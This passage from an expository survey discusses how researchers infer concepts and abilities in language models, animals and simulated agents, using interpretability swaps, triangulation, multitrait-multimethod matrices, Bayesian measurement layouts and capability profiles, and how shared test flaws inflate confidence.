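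The definition also depends on what the lens can detect. The lens has patterns only for words that are single tokens, and many names and concepts take several. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answered "Russian", and swapping the lens patterns for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the answer. If they had stopped there, the inference would have counted as automatic under the definition. They then built patterns for whole words from passages that led up to each word, and swapping those changed the answer to "German". A failed swap can therefore mean that the researchers lacked the right pattern, and they have to rule this out before calling a task automatic.

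### Outside assessments

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in research on consciousness. Their approval adds little independent evidence, because their theory inspired the experiments and they mostly interpret Anthropic's results rather than check them. The tests they suggested add more evidence. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three other philosophers and researchers are uncertain about parts of the case for a global workspace. But a model could have flexible knowledge without a global workspace. The swaps can show that several uses depend on a shared label even if the rest of the model is organised nothing like a brain.

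Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, checked some of the results. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), he accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives imperfect access to it. He also considers a simpler explanation for some of the swaps. A model's patterns for France and Paris might both contain a general "Frenchness". Swapping France for another country would then change the capital directly, without the model inferring it from the country.

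Hugo, "Bonjour" and the franc are all French, so a general push towards French things might produce all three. The same push might be too weak to overcome a page of Spanish, which would explain why the continuation didn't change. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude, because swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. If both swaps worked through Frenchness, they should have worked at about the same depth. But that comparison used questions with an unstated step, not the language passages. The line counts are harder to explain this way, because the letter S comes from the spelling of the number and has no such association with lines of about 65 characters.

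Nanda and two colleagues built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 texts. Nanda describes the core claims as replicated, but the individual results are mixed:

| Experiment on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports by a swap | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to hold something in mind | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping intermediate concepts in questions that involve several languages | Replicated |
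| Swapping the intermediate concept in factual questions | Worked, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and steps in arithmetic | Failed |

The factual questions matter most because their result is what the Frenchness explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris, whose patterns are closely related. He suggests that the failures with rhymes and arithmetic may come from mistakes by his team or from Qwen being a weaker model. Both suggestions are reasonable, but they mean that the replication supports a narrower conclusion than the original paper. It gives some independent evidence that the lens finds concepts that models use, but less evidence that models use those concepts as separate steps in reasoning.

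Nanda does not list the language or line-length swaps among the experiments his team repeated, so the evidence that one piece of information has separate flexible and automatic uses still comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and prompts, so other researchers can try to reproduce the results. With an open model, they could also make the Spanish swap at every token of the passage and look for the count that controls the line breaks.

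## Combining many tests into one estimate

Researchers who test a system in several ways often get conflicting results. Planning the tests together makes the results easier to combine. In 1993, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes recommended a strategy for animal research that she called triangulation. The experimenter trains an animal to respond to one cue, then tests it on a different cue linked to the first only by the concept being studied.

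Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen tried something like this in 1990. Chimpanzees watched two people point to different cups, one of which held food. One person had hidden the food, while the other had waited outside the room. The chimpanzees learned to take the advice of the person who had hidden it, but they might only have learned to follow whoever had stayed in the room. In the next test, both advisers stayed while a third person hid the food, and one adviser had a paper bag over their head. Staying in the room no longer distinguished the advisers, but the chimpanzees still tended to follow the one who could see.

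Heyes pointed out that the chimpanzees also got food for correct choices in the new test, so they could have learned a new cue during it. When Povinelli re-examined the results, he found that the chimpanzees had chosen at chance in the first few trials. Adams and Dickinson had avoided this problem with their rats by delivering no pellets in the final stage.

The two cues can also share something other than the concept. A paper bag hides a person's eyes, so a chimpanzee might choose whichever person's eyes are visible. Heyes later suggested letting an animal try on two pairs of goggles, one opaque and one see-through, that look the same apart from the colour of their rims. The animal would then choose between two people, each wearing one pair, and it could learn which one can see only from its own experience with the goggles. Triangulation is harder with a language model, because its training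 text may already connect almost any two cues.

### Patterns of error

Two systems that use different processes can get the same score, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes. In 2022, Taylor and colleagues proposed comparing animals, people and machines by their errors, biases and limits, an approach they called signature testing.

Research on infants' sense of number shows why the point where performance breaks down can be more informative than a score. In 2002, Feigenson, Carey and Hauser put crackers one at a time into two containers and let infants of 10 and 12 months crawl to one of them. The infants usually went to the larger number when choosing between one and two crackers or between two and three. They chose at chance between three and four, two and four, and three and six. If they had been estimating quantities, two against four should have been as easy as one against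 two, because the ratio is the same. Their failures fit the explanation that infants track individual objects and can follow only about three in each place.

Webb and colleagues also compared the mistakes that GPT-4 and people made on letter puzzles, and found that both often followed a valid alternative rule. Shared errors are weaker evidence in language models than in animals, because a model trained on human writing can pick up human mistakes. Different errors don't show that a machine lacks a concept, because it may apply the concept differently.

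### Separating an ability from the way it is tested

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to find out whether scores reflect an ability or the method of testing it. Researchers measure at least two abilities by at least two methods and calculate how strongly each pair of scores correlates. Campbell and Fiske called the resulting table a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is an invented one for 50 language models, which answered written questions about people's beliefs and about hidden objects, and also played games that depended on each:

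| | Beliefs, questions | Objects, questions | Beliefs, games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, questions | 0.70 | | |
| Beliefs, games | 0.35 | 0.25 | |
| Objects, games | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

If the tests measure the intended abilities, scores for the same ability should correlate across methods. In the table, these correlations are 0.35 for beliefs and 0.40 for objects. They are higher than the correlations between different abilities tested by different methods (0.25 and 0.20), as they should be. But they should also be higher than the correlations between different abilities tested by the same method, which are 0.70 and 0.65. A model's score on the belief questions is therefore a better guide to how well it answers questions in general than to how well it will use beliefs in a game.

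The method needs many systems, which is a problem with language models because larger ones tend to do better at everything, so even unrelated abilities will correlate. The matrix also describes the whole group, so it can't show whether one particular model passed by a shortcut. Factor analysis and item response theory, two common statistical methods for estimating abilities from test results, usually depend on the group too, so an estimate of one system's ability can change when researchers add other systems to the comparison.

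### Inferring one agent's abilities

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) estimate an agent's abilities from its own results alone. They tested their method in Animal-AI, a simulated arena in which an agent has to find and reach a reward. When the reward goes behind a wall, the agent needs object permanence, memory of which wall it was, and the navigation skill to get there. It could fail because it lacks any of these. If it does well on other tasks that require memory and navigation, the most likely explanation is that it lacks object permanence.

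The researchers first describe each task by its demands, such as how far away the reward is and how long it stays hidden. They then write a model, called a measurement layout, of how the demands and the agent's abilities combine to determine its chance of success. A simplified version with two abilities looks like this:

chance of success = σ(object permanence − hiding demand) × σ(navigation − navigation demand)

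Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. σ gives 50% when an ability equals the demand, and approaches 100% as the ability exceeds the demand by more. The formula multiplies the two probabilities because skill at navigation can't make up for forgetting that the reward exists. If one ability could make up for the other, the researchers would add the abilities instead.

Suppose an agent has an object-permanence ability of 2 and a navigation ability of 0, and the hiding demand is 1. On an easy route with a navigation demand of −2, its chance of success is σ(1) × σ(2) = 0.73 × 0.88, or 64%. On a hard route with a demand of 2, it is σ(1) × σ(−2) = 0.73 × 0.12, or 9%. An agent with the same navigation ability but perfect object permanence would still succeed only 12% of the time on the hard route, so the low score is no evidence against object permanence.

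It helps to compare this agent with another that navigates well, with an ability of 4, but has an object-permanence ability of only −1:

| Task | Good object permanence, poor navigation | Poor object permanence, good navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reward, easy route | 64% | 12% |
| Hidden reward, hard route | 9% | 10% |
| Visible reward, hard route | 12% | 88% |

Researchers can't distinguish the two agents by testing them with the hidden reward on the hard route, however often they repeat the test. On the easy route, the first agent is about 5.4 times as likely to succeed. If a researcher starts out thinking that the two agents are equally likely, one success raises the probability that it is the first agent to 84%. Real layouts involve more abilities, and researchers have no short list of candidates. They therefore use a program that searches for combinations of abilities that would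 make the agent's results probable, and reports an average and a margin of uncertainty for each ability.

### Results in the Animal-AI arena

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 agents that had entered the Animal-AI Olympics competition. They used 69 simple tasks in which the reward varied in size, distance and direction. They used the results to estimate each agent's ability to navigate and see, its preference for left or right, and the unexplained variation in its performance.

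Two agents, Thursday and MadStorks, succeeded on 30% and 28% of tasks. The researchers concluded that Thursday navigated better but lost that advantage because it strongly preferred turning right. This is plausible but far from certain, because the navigation estimates were 0.71 for Thursday and 0.39 for MadStorks, with standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.33. The 69 tasks are too few to distinguish finely between weak agents.

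As a check, the researchers hid a fifth of the tasks from the program and had it predict the agents' results on them. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, its predictions were better than those based on the agent's overall success rate. This shows that the estimates are useful, but they could still be wrong, since nobody knew the agents' true abilities.

The researchers therefore simulated how 30 agents with abilities they had chosen would perform on a set of object-permanence tests. In some tests, the reward drops behind one of three screens and the agent has to commit to one ramp. In others, it falls into one of up to 12 holes. In a third kind, based on experiments with chicks, the reward rolls away, the lights go out, and the reward changes direction in the dark before ending up behind a screen. Corresponding tasks with a visible reward tested the other skills. The hiding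 demand was the number of seconds the reward was out of sight multiplied by the number of places it could be.

One team created the agents, and another tried to work out their abilities without knowing how the first had made them. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did particularly well with agents that had object permanence but a specific weakness, such as trouble with ramps or lava. Many of its mistakes involved agents that differed in ways the layout didn't include. One simulated agent did well when the reward was behind a screen at the end of a ramp but passed only 10% of the other tests. The layout had no term for the type of test, so the program estimated that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms.

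The most serious failure involved two agents that the researchers called fraudsters, which had no object permanence and went to where they had last seen the reward. They succeeded on 99% and 94% of tasks, and the program estimated their object permanence to be as high as a perfect agent's. Only the tests based on chicks could expose them, because in those tests going to where the reward was last visible led the agent into lava. The researchers had 36 of these tests, compared with 359 ramp tests and 191 with holes.

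Burden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the tests that can distinguish the two kinds of agent. It would be better to add the fraudsters' rule, going to the last place they saw the reward, to the layout as a rival explanation. Thirty-six failures in lava would be extremely improbable for an agent with object permanence and entirely expected for one following that rule. The program had enough data to distinguish the two, but its layout didn't include the rule as a possible explanation.

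### Profiles of language models

Later researchers have applied the same idea to language models, mostly by adding difficulty ratings to existing benchmarks. *Beyond the high score* (2025) uses measurement layouts to study cooperation in groups of agents. It explains that researchers using these layouts supply the demands of each task, whereas in item response theory they estimate its difficulty from the results.

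Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for rating a question's demands, from level 0 to level 5 and above. For example, a false-belief story might rate 4 for reasoning about minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. A language model rated 16,108 questions on all 18 scales. The questions came from 20 benchmarks (*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, 2026). Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and estimated each one's abilities from how its success rate fell as each demand rose.

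Two of the scales measure things that can make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it is supposed to test. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one. The other is volume. Ten easy sums are harder than one if every answer must be right, but they don't require more understanding of arithmetic. The researchers also rated how easily a model could guess each answer.

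Many benchmarks lacked a good range of difficulty for the ability they were meant to measure, or required other abilities as well. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while models that reason at length before answering had an advantage in logic, mathematics and reasoning about minds. The ratings also predicted which individual questions a model would get right better than other methods did, especially on benchmarks that had not been used to fit the predictions.

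Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, applied measurement layouts to six models from Google and OpenAI. They used 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks and averaged the ratings of two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. They started with 18 abilities, dropped two because the raters didn't agree on them, and merged the rest into eight because questions that demanded one often demanded another. These are the results for five of the eight, averaged over the six models:

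| Ability | Questions that need it | Correct answers on those questions | Estimated ability | Strongest correlation with another estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 99% | 59.0% | 5.59 | 0.27 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 65.2% | 4.08 | 0.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 94% | 57.3% | 1.99 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning about means and ends | 92% | 56.8% | 1.22 | 0.66 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 45.8% | 0.29 | 0.73 |

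The models were about equally accurate on questions that needed knowledge and questions that needed planning, but the estimates of the two abilities differ greatly. Nearly every question needs both, so accuracy alone can't separate them. The layout estimates each ability from how success changes as the demand for it rises while the other demands vary.

Object permanence has the lowest estimate and the highest correlation with another ability. Because of this correlation, the program could change one estimate and still fit the answers well by adjusting the other. But the possible adjustments are small, since the standard deviation for object permanence averages only 0.15. If the layout is right, object permanence is these models' weakest ability. The greater doubt is about the layout. If questions about hidden objects were hard for a reason missing from the list of abilities, the program would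 lower its estimate of object permanence instead, as Burden's program did for the agent that was good only at ramp tests.

Prunty and colleagues also tested their method on 20 simulated agents with known abilities. The average correlation between the estimated and true abilities was 0.84. But they simulated the agents with the same formula the program used to estimate their abilities, so the result shows only that the method works if the formula is correct. They acknowledge this and leave testing the formula on real tasks to later work.

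The simulations also showed a limit of such profiles. If the program raises every ability by the same amount and lowers the formula's constant to match, its predictions stay the same. When each agent had its own constant, the program recovered the shape of the agent's profile well (a correlation of 0.92) but not its overall level (0.12). Giving all the agents the same constant raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98, so researchers can compare agents with each other. A profile can show that a model is worse at tracking hidden objects than at answering factual questions, but researchers still have to decide what level of ability would count as having object permanence.

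### Evidence from inside a model

All of these estimates rely on behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, ranks three levels of evidence for claims about what a machine understands. Behavioural evidence comes from testing the system without looking inside. Representational evidence shows what information a probe can read from its activity. Mechanistic evidence, which the book considers the strongest, comes from interventions that show whether the model uses that information. The book rates how much of each exists for language models:

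| Subject | Behavioural | Representational | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | Extensive | Growing | Sparse |
| World models | Growing | Growing | Growing |
| Theory of mind | Extensive | Sparse | Sparse |
| Self-knowledge | Growing | Sparse | Sparse |

The book lists almost no second- or third-level evidence for language models that act as agents, with tools and a memory. Interventions require access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers mostly study small models, while companies study their own larger ones.

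The ranking is right about what each kind of evidence can show when it is done well. But when an intervention shows that a state affects an answer, it shows this only for the tasks that researchers tried. Gurnee and colleagues swapped Spanish for French inside Claude and tested several kinds of behaviour, which is how they learned that the label affected some tasks and not others. An intervention that changes one answer can leave as much doubt about a concept's range as one correct answer does. The book's standard is better than the ranking suggests, because it requires robust behaviour together with an internal representation and evidence that the system uses it.

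Researchers could combine behavioural tests, probes and interventions in a single estimate, since the result of a probe or an intervention also has a probability under each explanation. In the tests based on chicks, for example, an agent with object permanence should represent where the reward went in the dark, whereas a fraudster needs to represent only where the reward was last visible. If a good probe could find the last visible location but not where the reward went, that would be strong evidence for the fraudster's rule, even in an agent that had passed every other test.

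### Who chooses the abilities

A measurement layout estimates only the abilities its designers include. If they include "object permanence" and rate how much each task demands it, the program will return a number for it, whether or not any single ability explains the results. Factor analysis extracts the abilities from the scores instead, but the result still depends on which systems and tests the researchers include, and someone has to name the factors.

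The choice also depends on the system. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) argue in *Just aware enough* that no fixed set of tests could assess both a swarm of delivery robots and a language model, because the two systems need to respond to different things. Abilities that belong in a useful profile of one may be irrelevant to the other.

A further problem is that the language model rating the demands may misjudge them. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies scales written by people, and that language models do this much as human experts do. Their use of two raters from different companies also helps. However, one rater, Gemini 3 Flash, was also among the six models they tested. If it misunderstands what makes a question about hidden objects difficult, it may misjudge the demand and get the question wrong for the same reason. Using a rater that isn't being tested would remove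 this overlap, although different models can share a misunderstanding.

Some tasks can be made harder by increasing the size of the problem, so nobody needs to rate their difficulty. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this approach. In one task, the model receives a list of between 2 and 500 numbers and a position in it. Longer lists are generally harder, so length gives an objective measure of how much the task demands. But length doesn't show which ability the task demands. A model might fail on a long list because it loses its place or because it misunderstands what a position is.

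Good predictions are some evidence that the abilities were well chosen, but they don't prove that the abilities are named correctly. For example, a scale labelled "object permanence" might predict success because it picks out questions with complicated spatial descriptions. To test the label, researchers could write pairs of questions that differ only in whether the object is hidden. If the label is right, a model should succeed less often when the object is hidden, by about as much as its estimated ability predicts.

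### When tests share a flaw

Adding tests can make an estimate look more certain without making it more accurate. In the odds example with three tests, each pass counted in full only because the tests were independent. Measurement layouts usually assume that, once the model accounts for a system's abilities and biases, the system's results on different questions are also independent. A shortcut that works throughout a benchmark breaks this assumption.

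A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter:

effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the correlation that remains between their results after accounting for ability. With 2,000 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, the effective number is about 20, and adding more questions of the same kind cannot raise it above 20. Ten benchmarks of 200 questions each, with the same correlation within each benchmark but no flaw in common, would have an effective number of about 183.

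Prunty and colleagues drew 4,863 of their questions from three theory-of-mind benchmarks, all made up of written stories or conversations followed by questions. Their formula has no term for the benchmark a question comes from, so a habit that works across one benchmark counts as thousands of separate signs of social ability. Their margins of uncertainty are therefore probably too narrow. They aimed to take no more than a tenth of the questions from any one benchmark, which limits the effect of a flaw in one of them but not of a flaw that all three share.

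One flaw that many benchmarks can share is that the model has already seen the published tests. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) recommends generating new scenarios and varying them during an evaluation so that a model can't rely on familiar items. But new items don't help if they keep the same cue. For example, the "fraudster" agents in the Animal-AI arena would have passed any number of new ramp tests that kept the cue they relied on.

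Researchers can add a term for each benchmark and each method so that the program can attribute part of a good score to the method. Campbell and Fiske separated out the effect of method by comparing correlations. Researchers can also leave out a whole method when estimating abilities, then try to predict its results. Zhou and colleagues' success with new benchmarks is encouraging, but those benchmarks also consisted of written questions, so a weakness common to all such questions could have gone undetected. A harder test would be to estimate a model's object permanence from its answers to written questions, then predict how often it will find a hidden reward in an arena like Animal-AI.
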